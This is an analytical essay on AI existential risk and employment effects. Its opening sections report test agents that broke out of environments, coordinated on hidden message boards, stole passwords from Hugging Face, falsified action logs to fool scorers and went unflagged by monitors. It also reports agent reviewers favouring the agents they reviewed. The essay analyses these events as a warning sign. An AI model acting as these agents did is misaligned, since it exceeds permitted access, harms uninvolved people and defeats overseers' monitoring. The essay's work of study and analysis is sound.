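OpenAI missed signs of trouble with its agents for weeks. An agent left the first known message for other agents on 12 May. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but OpenAI admits that the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the messages meant. They closed the known hole and restarted the tests, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other missed signs, including models breaking out of their test environments.

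Much of this was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI already had systems that check agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. AISI had a similar experience, in which its general security system detected the agents after about three days and staff stopped all the tests within an hour. With GPT-6.1 Astra, testing worked as it should, and the model was never released to the public.

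Examining AI systems' behaviour may get harder, however. METR had about 1,300 records to examine, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so its three investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. Grossi's worry about oversight that relies on aligned AI therefore already applies in practice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often favoured the agent whose record they were reading. METR noticed no lies from them but was not confident that it would have.

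OpenAI's monitors also depend on agents stating their plans openly in their reasoning, as these agents did. At least a fifth of them showed interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent managed it in small experiments, but they were nearly always trying to fool the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. A system that tried to hide from its developers would be a much harder test of the monitors than these agents were.

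### How much damage was there?

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained passwords to other systems, which would be a serious crime if a person did it. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. AISI has found no real-world harm from the actions in its tests, partly because a volunteer happened to spot the malicious code and rejected it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI's agents also broke into Australia's public health insurance system, and OpenAI found more than 50 cases of agents posting users' pictures to photo-sharing sites.

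The damage is real, and most of it fell on people who had not agreed to take part in a test. It is still tiny by the standard of the existential argument, because Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than a trillion dollars in damage.

### Warning shot or ordinary failure?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". On this reading, the cases support the early premises of the harm claim. Training produced systems that broke rules they understood, gained access and resources without permission, and cooperated to do things no single agent could have done. The company responsible learned of the incident after the victim did, even though it had some of the best safety researchers in the world and a financial interest in avoiding the embarrassment.

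The other reading is that these were ordinary failures of specification and security. OpenAI gave hacking tools to systems built to persist, set them impossible tasks and left the monitors off. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, mentions some commentators' theory that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, though it is hard to see what AISI, a government body, would gain from that.

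The effect of changing the conditions is good evidence for the second reading. OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack computer infrastructure during the same test, and found that giving the model the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A fault that ordinary precautions can reduce this much does not look like a deep hostility to human control. The UK tests also took place with the developers' safety filters off and open access to the internet, which is not how the public uses these models.

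But a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs millions of agents. If one agent in ten would attack under test conditions before the reduction, one in a thousand would still do so after it. Developers also use their newest models internally before anyone else can, often with fewer safeguards. If a dangerous system ever appears, it will probably appear in a laboratory first, so the unusual conditions of these tests are not a reason to ignore them.

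The two readings also disagree less than they seem to. The harm claim does not require malice, and Russell's cancer-curing machine also fails because its goal is badly specified. Saying that the agents were just trying to pass a test explains how such harm could arise but does not rule it out. The second reading adds the prediction that developers can fix such failures as they come up. That prediction concerns the fourth claim, where the evidence is weakest.

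### Would it grow into a catastrophe?

A few findings suggest that misbehaviour gets worse as systems improve. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable and less obedient. At OpenAI, the agents that drove the attack were those that spent the most effort on reasoning. Hadshar cites an experiment in which more capable agents, given a slightly wrong goal, strayed further from what their designers wanted, sometimes suddenly. These findings don't establish a trend that can be extended to superintelligence. A model can also become less obedient because of one bad training decision, which the next version corrects. OpenAI plans to keep the same underlying model and retrain it.

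Thorstad argues that no known case of goal misgeneralization comes close to what a catastrophe would require, and the 2026 cases do not clearly refute him. The agents' goal was to pass a test that would end within days, which gave them a use for a stolen password but not for permanent control of a country.

The agents also had scruples, though inconsistent ones. One proposed politely emailing a researcher, from an account it had no right to use, to ask for access to some data. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation. An agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines decided that this would be unethical, but went on using the stolen password. A few refused to take part at all. Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing a bank, and this reasoning partly applies to these agents. Their values did not stop most of them from using access they had no right to, but did stop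 some of them from manipulating people or damaging machines. It would be unwise to rely on such patchy values in a more powerful system, but they are not the total indifference to people that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

None of the about 1,300 agents told a human what was going on, and METR found only three to six that considered it. This is probably the investigation's most discouraging result for anyone hoping that well-behaved AI systems would help restrain the others, as in Dung's world of many AI systems.

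In the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 before any of these incidents, Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. They concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The summer's events are consistent with that conclusion. The agents escaped control, but people regained it by revoking their passwords, stopping the tests and locking the research model away. METR's separate judgement that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe also fits the report's conclusion. Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring than it used to be.

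The most important question here is whether the agents would have done something much worse, given a reason and an opportunity. The agreement between OpenAI and METR excluded that question from the investigation, along with how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's remedies would remove its causes. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent researchers to study the excluded questions after incidents like this one, and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

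## Arguments from expert opinion, analogy and high stakes

Most people form a view on existential risk from a short argument rather than by working through six premises or reading an incident report. The argument may be that experts are worried, that more intelligent species dominate less intelligent ones, or that extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it is too much. Sceptics have short arguments too. Some of these arguments are relevant to the arrival claim or the harm claim, and several are relevant to neither.

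### The appeal to experts

The argument from expert opinion has two premises: people who understand AI think it might destroy humanity, and they are in a good position to judge. The best-known evidence for the first is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* of 30 May 2023, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Center, a nonprofit, wanted to make it easier for people to voice such concerns.

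The statement shows that some insiders share the worry. But it gives no probability, date or mechanism, and someone could sign it while thinking the chance of extinction was one in two hundred.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected answers for the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

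The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

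The low response rate matters if worried researchers were more likely to reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a 2024 forum post about the previous round, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supposed that they were three times as likely to. The share giving at least a 10 per cent chance would then fall from 40 per cent to about 20. The same assumption would cut the newer figure from 51 per cent to about 26, which would still leave a quarter of the field with a serious worry. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for participation bias in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by comparing response rates among groups. Such checks can't rule out this bias, because nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think about extinction.

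Critics also object that the question's framing favours the idea of an AI apocalypse, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four different wordings got similar answers. In the 2023 survey, the share giving at least a 10 per cent chance ranged from 38 to 51 per cent depending on the wording, so the wording has some effect but does not seem to explain the whole result.

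Agreement between AI systems and the experts adds no evidence beyond the experts' own opinions. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and arrived at a headline figure of 10 per cent, but warns that the models probably echo published polls of experts.

### Different questions, different percentages

Respondents to AI Impacts' main question did not have to assume that powerful AI arrives. Their answers, like Hinton's earlier figure of 10 to 20 per cent, therefore combine the two claims, and readers can't tell from them how much support each claim has.

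*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, which asked a different question. It asked about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", so respondents took its arrival for granted. The median chance they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 5 per cent, and the median for an "extremely good" one was 20 per cent. Because the questions differed, the 5 per cent and the 10 per cent from 2024 do not show a trend.

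The individual estimates that circulated in autumn 2026 are even harder to compare.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Everyone dies | None given | None |
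| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Median researcher, December 2024 | 10% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | None |

Hubinger's figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and Hinton's comes from International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Irving gave his own figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) repeats Williams's figure from a press report.

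Williams looks like the most pessimistic of them, but his estimate applies only if nobody acts. Suppose he thinks that regulation or a slowdown is as likely as not, and that it would cut the risk to 5 per cent. His unconditional estimate would then be:

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.375

A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that some forecasters who give low odds of doom probably expect governments to step in. Someone who cites such a forecast as a reason not to regulate is relying on an estimate that depends on regulation happening.

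Other surveys cover catastrophes far smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. The 272 experts surveyed judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual.

### Who counts as an expert?

Researchers who publish at AI conferences know how training works and where it goes wrong, which helps them judge part of the harm claim, such as how hard it is to control what a system learns. But whether people would then permanently lose control also depends on governments, armies, biology and the economy, and a researcher who designs image classifiers has no special knowledge of these.

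The latest survey also gives a reason to doubt its respondents' forecasts. Their answers implied an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey's own team could not explain the 56-year gap. Since the dates shifted so much with the description of automation, the respondents' probabilities of extinction may also be unstable.

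Superforecasters, who have good records of predicting events, are an alternative to AI experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median AI expert gave 62 per cent. So people who are good at forecasting are not necessarily relaxed about AI. But superforecasters earned their records on questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction. Hinton acknowledges this difficulty with his own 10 per cent estimate, saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

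Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. This spread is a good reason not to treat 10 per cent as a measurement, but a poor reason to use zero instead. Gizmodo quotes the researchers who ran the survey, who said of their 2023 results that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth" but are "one important piece of the puzzle". That seems about right. Expert opinion shows that the question deserves investigation, but the investigation has to rely on other evidence.

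### Gorillas and their successors

Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. Some researchers argue that if people build machines that exceed them in intelligence as they exceed gorillas, human survival will depend on what the machines decide. Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a similar argument the second species argument.

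The gorilla analogy does not support the arrival claim, because it assumes the machines already exist. It gives some support to the harm claim by suggesting that more intelligent beings gain control over less intelligent ones, but it does not show how the machines would use that control. People have destroyed much of the gorillas' habitat without malice, and some work hard to save them. Gorillas are disempowered but not extinct, so even a perfect analogy would point more clearly to human disempowerment than to human extinction.

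Carlsmith takes the risk seriously but qualifies the comparison with gorillas. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice, yet mice don't live at their mercy, so greater intelligence alone is not enough for control. Humans probably also needed language and the ability to build on what earlier generations learned, and people already have both. They might be much less intelligent than a superintelligence, but unlike gorillas they would have laws, laboratories and armies.

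His other caveat is that people design their successors, whereas gorillas had no say in how humans evolved. This is reassuring only to the extent that developers design them well. People also designed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not intend what they did. The strength of the analogy therefore depends on whether developers can align AI, which has to be established separately.

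The argument rests on a single case, because only one species dominates the planet. It is most useful against people who assume that a more intelligent machine would remain under control simply because people made it.

### Small chances and large losses

The argument from high stakes is that extinction would be so great a loss that even a small chance of it justifies expensive precautions. This lowers the probability threshold for acting, but it doesn't support the arrival claim or the harm claim.

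The high-stakes argument uses expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 83 million lives. Suppose an $830 billion safety programme would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. It would save an expected 8.3 million lives, at a cost of $100,000 each. US transport officials value a prevented death at more than $10 million, so by that standard the programme would be well worth its cost.

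The sum changes if the risk is much smaller, or if people not yet born are counted. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10 million billion (10^16) future lives.

| Risk before the programme | Cost per expected life, people alive now | Cost per expected life, 10^16 future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | About 8 cents |
| 1 in a million | $1 billion | $830 |
| 1 in a billion | $1 trillion | $830,000 |

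If only living people count, the programme's value depends heavily on the probability, and it is a waste of money when the risk is one in a million. If all future people count equally, it looks worthwhile even at one in a billion. The standard objection to the argument is that, once the stakes are high enough, a more or less made-up probability can outweigh every ordinary use of the money. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet, promises a vast reward tomorrow, and answers each doubt by promising more.

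The best reply is that the case for AI safety doesn't need such tiny probabilities. If the risk is 1 per cent, the programme is justified even without counting people not yet born. But the 1 per cent estimate needs support, and in public debate that support is usually expert opinion. The argument from high stakes is therefore only as strong as the argument from expert opinion, or as the longer arguments about whether AGI will arrive and cause harm.

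A further objection is that precautions can also lead to deaths. If the programme delayed powerful AI, and the delay postponed medical advances that would have saved ten million people, it would do more harm than good on the figures for people alive now. Another comment on Hanania's post replies that much of the chance of survival comes from futures in which AI never becomes superhuman, so there would be no miraculous cures to postpone. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that every future without extinction brings the full benefits of AI. But it's still necessary to estimate both the benefits and the harms of a precaution, and to ask whether it would work, since a badly designed ban might not reduce the risk however many lives are at stake.

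### "It only predicts text"

Sceptics often argue that a language model just predicts the next word, so it has no understanding or aims and can't be dangerous. If sound, this argument would refute the arrival claim for language models, because prediction would never produce general ability. It would also undermine the harm claim, because a system without aims would have no reason to take control.

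The description fits the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by rewarding it for completing tasks, and connect it to tools that act on what it writes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers produced only text, but some of it was code that worked whether or not they understood, in the philosophers' sense, what they were doing.

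The argument is stronger if it claims only that systems that learn mainly from text may stay weak at judgement or at handling the physical world, which is close to Marcus's view. That would be a reason to expect AGI later, but it would not show that AGI is impossible, since developers can also use other methods.

### "Nobody could prove it wrong"

In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained that people who predict an AI catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and can't say what would prove them wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a similar criticism in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable so they don't become like religious ones.

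If the charge is correct, it still refutes neither claim, because an untestable statement can be true. The charge counts only against people who present such a statement as science. It also applies to the reassuring claim that superintelligence would be safe, which is just as hard to test in advance, and a failed test of that claim would be much worse. Irving's title makes the related point that the answers may come too late.

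Parts of the case are testable, however. A prediction that AGI will arrive by 2035 could prove false, as could the predictions that training agents to persist makes them harder to keep within limits and that more capable models deceive their overseers more often. Decades of living safely with AI far more capable than people would count heavily against the claim about harm.

The objection is stronger against vague mechanisms. Scripps News compares the extinction forecasts with Elon Musk's promises about Mars, which anyone can check by asking whether his company has a working vehicle. When Scripps asked how AI would kill everyone, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said that a much smarter system could trick a person into making a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that assembling a virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature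 and order right, and that an attempt would more likely fail. This dispute is about evidence, and virologists could help settle it. People who give a high probability of extinction within ten years should say which steps of this kind they expect, and when.

### "It suits the companies"

Some critics argue that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, attracts investors and gives their executives a central role in policy. Even if that is true, it doesn't refute the claims about existential risk or near-term job loss. People who sell fire alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The companies' motives do make their statements weaker evidence, since people who gain from being believed deserve less trust.

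Swoboda and colleagues doubt that AI companies talk up the risk of extinction for their own benefit. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the talk. Industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers. Talking them up would be risky for an AI company because it invites regulation. They also cite OpenAI whistleblowers who alleged that the company's agreements stopped employees from warning regulators about safety risks.

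Jacob Coxon gave a similar account when he resigned, saying that the fear "is not a marketing stunt" and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He had left the industry by then, but the people who stay have mixed motives. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former laboratory employees. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

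This objection applies less to the AI Impacts surveys. They probably under-represent researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

### "The real problem is people"

Some critics accept that AI could do terrible harm but locate the danger in human carelessness, greed and poor judgement. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. In outline, it runs:

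1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about AGI, superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Even if every step were sound, the argument would refute neither claim, because its conclusion is about where to spend money. That conclusion could hold even if AI arrives and would be catastrophic in careless hands. Many researchers share the instinct behind the argument. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which most saw the major risks in how people might use AI. But about 64 per cent also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

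Swoboda and colleagues think the first step is either doubtful or empty. Separate teams might each behave responsibly, and others might still combine their results into something dangerous. A defender can call the failure to foresee this a human failing, but then every technological accident involves one, and the first step is no longer specific to AI.

The last step is even weaker. People can't reduce the failings that matter without knowing which ones they are, and to find out they may need to study the scenarios they would neglect if they followed the argument. In the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's failure to run its monitors was a human failing, but working out what the monitors should look for meant studying how agents cooperate, hide their actions and try to get passwords.

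Some failings may also be impossible to correct. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, disagree so much about the risk that at least one group of top experts must be fundamentally wrong. If superintelligence is dangerous and humanity gets only one chance to handle it, it is hard to rely on a plan that depends on people becoming wiser in time.

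## How automating tasks does and does not remove jobs

Forecasts of job loss often assume that if AI can do a task, the people who do that task will lose their jobs. In 2016 Hinton applied this reasoning to radiologists, telling a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that ten years later radiologists are in greater demand, and that some imaging centres have backlogs of more than a month.

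Hinton was roughly right about the technology. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, including tools that spot possible tumours and help draft reports. But radiologists also check what they see against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain the result and sign the report. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu describe most jobs as bundles of tasks like these, which someone has to do together. An ageing population also needed more scans, so radiologists had plenty to do even if they read each scan faster.

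### From tasks to workers

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) presents a widely used model of how automation affects demand for labour. In the model, production consists of tasks, each done by people or machines. When machines take over a task, the same output needs less human work (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so firms may sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do (the productivity effect). Firms may also invent new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

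Displacement reduces the demand for labour and the other two effects raise it. A simple equation shows how much they have to offset:

total pay = value of output × workers' share of it

If automation cuts workers' share of output from 60 to 57 per cent, output has to grow by just over 5 per cent to keep total pay where it was. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces may not bring that much growth, so it can be worse for workers than one that saves much more.

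People who point out that technology has always created new jobs rely on the productivity and reinstatement effects. These effects are real, but their size varies. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their paper because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks were created and productivity grew more slowly.

For a single occupation, the arithmetic is simpler:

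workers needed = volume of work × human hours per unit ÷ hours per worker

A hypothetical firm prepares 50,000 tax returns a year. Each return takes three hours and each employee works 1,500 hours a year, so the firm needs 100 people. Software then automates 30 per cent of the hours.

| | Returns per year | Human hours per return | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50,000 | 3.0 | 100 |
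| After, with the same demand | 50,000 | 2.1 | 70 |
| After, with 30% more demand | 65,000 | 2.1 | 91 |
| After, with 43% more demand | 71,400 | 2.1 | 100 |

If demand stays flat, the firm needs 30 fewer people. To keep all 100, it has to find 43 per cent more work, because each return now takes 70 per cent of the labour it did before.

Whether demand grows that much depends on prices and on what customers want. Suppose wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, so its price falls by 30 per cent. If customers keep spending the same total, they buy 43 per cent more returns and the firm still needs all its workers. If wages make up only half the price, the price falls by 15 per cent and the same spending buys about 18 per cent more returns, enough for 82 workers. In practice, few people want a second tax return even at a lower price, but doctors can nearly always use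 more scans.

Checking time and working hours also affect how many people the firm needs. If checking the software's work takes a third of the time it saves, each return takes 2.4 hours and the firm needs 80 people with flat demand. If everyone's working year falls to 1,050 hours, the firm can keep all 100, though someone has to bear the cost if their pay doesn't fall too.

A firm can also go from 100 workers to 70 without dismissing anyone. If a tenth of its staff leave each year and it doesn't replace them, it reaches 70 in under four years. The people it would otherwise have hired still lose out.

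### What exposure measures count

Researchers can't observe next year's human hours per unit, so they usually start from exposure. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They meant that automation might become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two, but people often repeated the number as a forecast of unemployment. It did badly as a forecast, since US unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

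In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published a measure for language models that scores individual tasks instead of whole occupations. A task's score, called β, is 1 if a language model alone could let someone do the task at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "observed exposure", which adds evidence of what people actually do with AI. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and if Anthropic sees enough work-related use of its Claude models for it. It gets full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if Claude is helping a person. Anthropic then averages the tasks by the share of working time each takes up. An imaginary office job shows how far the two measures can differ:

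| Task | Share of working time | β | Observed use of AI | Weight in observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 40% | 1 | Helps the worker | 0.5 |
| Checking accounts | 40% | 0.5 | None | 0 |
| Meeting clients | 20% | 0 | None | 0 |

Averaged by time, this job has a β of 60 per cent and an observed exposure of 20 per cent. The gaps in real occupations are about as wide. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks, but coverage on Anthropic's measure is only 33 per cent. Authorising drug refills has a β of 1, but Anthropic has never seen Claude do it. Computer programmers are the most exposed, with 75 per cent coverage, followed by customer service representatives. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no coverage at all.

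Observed exposure is closer to what employers are doing now, but it covers only one company's customers, and that company sells the product being measured. People may be automating other work with other companies' models.

### Why exposure does not forecast job loss

β makes no distinction between a task that takes half as long with AI and one that needs no human time at all. Two occupations could both score 100 per cent, and one might keep half its hours while the other kept none.

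Even a perfect estimate of the hours saved would leave out demand. The tax firm could save the same 30 per cent of its hours and end up with 70 jobs or 100. Measures of exposure also leave out costs, legal restrictions and the way tasks depend on one another. Anthropic cites work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb on jobs in which every task is essential to the result. In such jobs, AI might have little effect on employment until it reaches all the tasks.

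TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviews 28 widely cited publications and finds that 13 report or predict significant displacement, 13 consider the outcome unclear, and 2 expect new jobs to make up for the losses. More than half of the first group asked an AI model to judge whether AI could do workers' tasks. TechEquity is an advocacy group and clearly distrusts the companies' account of AI, but it is right that these studies need to show, rather than assume, that an employer will replace a worker once AI can do the work.

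Past forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable give further reason for caution. Anthropic notes that a prominent estimate classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

Anthropic also compared its measure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Each extra 10 percentage points of observed exposure went with 0.6 points less projected growth. At that rate, an occupation with 75 per cent observed exposure would be projected to grow only 4.5 points less over the decade than one with none. β alone had no correlation with the projections. This is a weak test, since it compares one set of expectations with another, but it does not support reading an exposure score as a percentage of jobs lost.

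### The Stanford payroll study

Actual employment is better evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, a large US payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by β and measure how employment has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

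They find no widespread job displacement. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. In the two most exposed groups, their employment fell by about 11 per cent, while in the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. That gives the study's best-known figure:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of these young workers lost their jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap.

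The gap also comes from employers hiring fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations, much as the tax firm would if it waited for people to leave. Young workers already in those occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations.

Some details suggest that AI is a cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those where it mostly helps the worker. Young people's employment fell only in the first group. The overall gap also widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.

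Other explanations have been harder to rule out than one might think from the headline figure, a difference of about 18 percentage points in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed groups of occupations. Google economists blamed higher interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reports, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the difference. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation reduces it to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to 8 points, and it is no longer statistically significant.

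It isn't clear which figure is better. If something else has hurt graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect.

The payroll sample may also overstate the gap nationally. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey figure could easily be zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in the survey grew faster in the most exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain about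 half of that result.

The study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is good evidence that fewer young people are getting into certain office jobs at large firms. It is weaker evidence of why, and they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

### Is remote work to blame?

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) offers remote work as a rival explanation. When people work from home, managers find it harder to supervise beginners, and beginners learn more slowly, so employers have a reason to prefer experienced staff. The occupations most suited to remote work are also largely the ones most exposed to AI (the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match). Researchers who look only at AI exposure could therefore mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

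Lambert and Schindler test this on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, AI exposure and remote work both predict a fall in the share of new hires who are junior. A gap in suitability for remote work as large as the one between carpenters and financial analysts is associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points by 2025. When they include both factors at once, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

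The timing also fits remote work better than AI. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. Federal Reserve research described in Fortune found that the gap between younger and older workers rose briefly in 2020 and then returned to normal in jobs requiring physical presence, such as nursing, but never returned to normal in jobs that people can do remotely. The researchers estimate that remote work could account for up to 64 per cent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. The economist Joshua Mask separately found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI, according to Temple University (2026).

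Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap of 18 points falls only to 15 when they allow for remote work alone. They also find the same pattern in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two teams use different data and define "junior" differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

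Lambert and Schindler's result concerns the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and they say it does not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market. The gap in the payroll data has grown since then. The two explanations can also both be true. Deming argues that remote work made junior jobs easier to hand to AI by splitting them into separate pieces of written work. If so, it may not make much sense to divide the decline between the two causes.

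### Registers, surveys and unemployment

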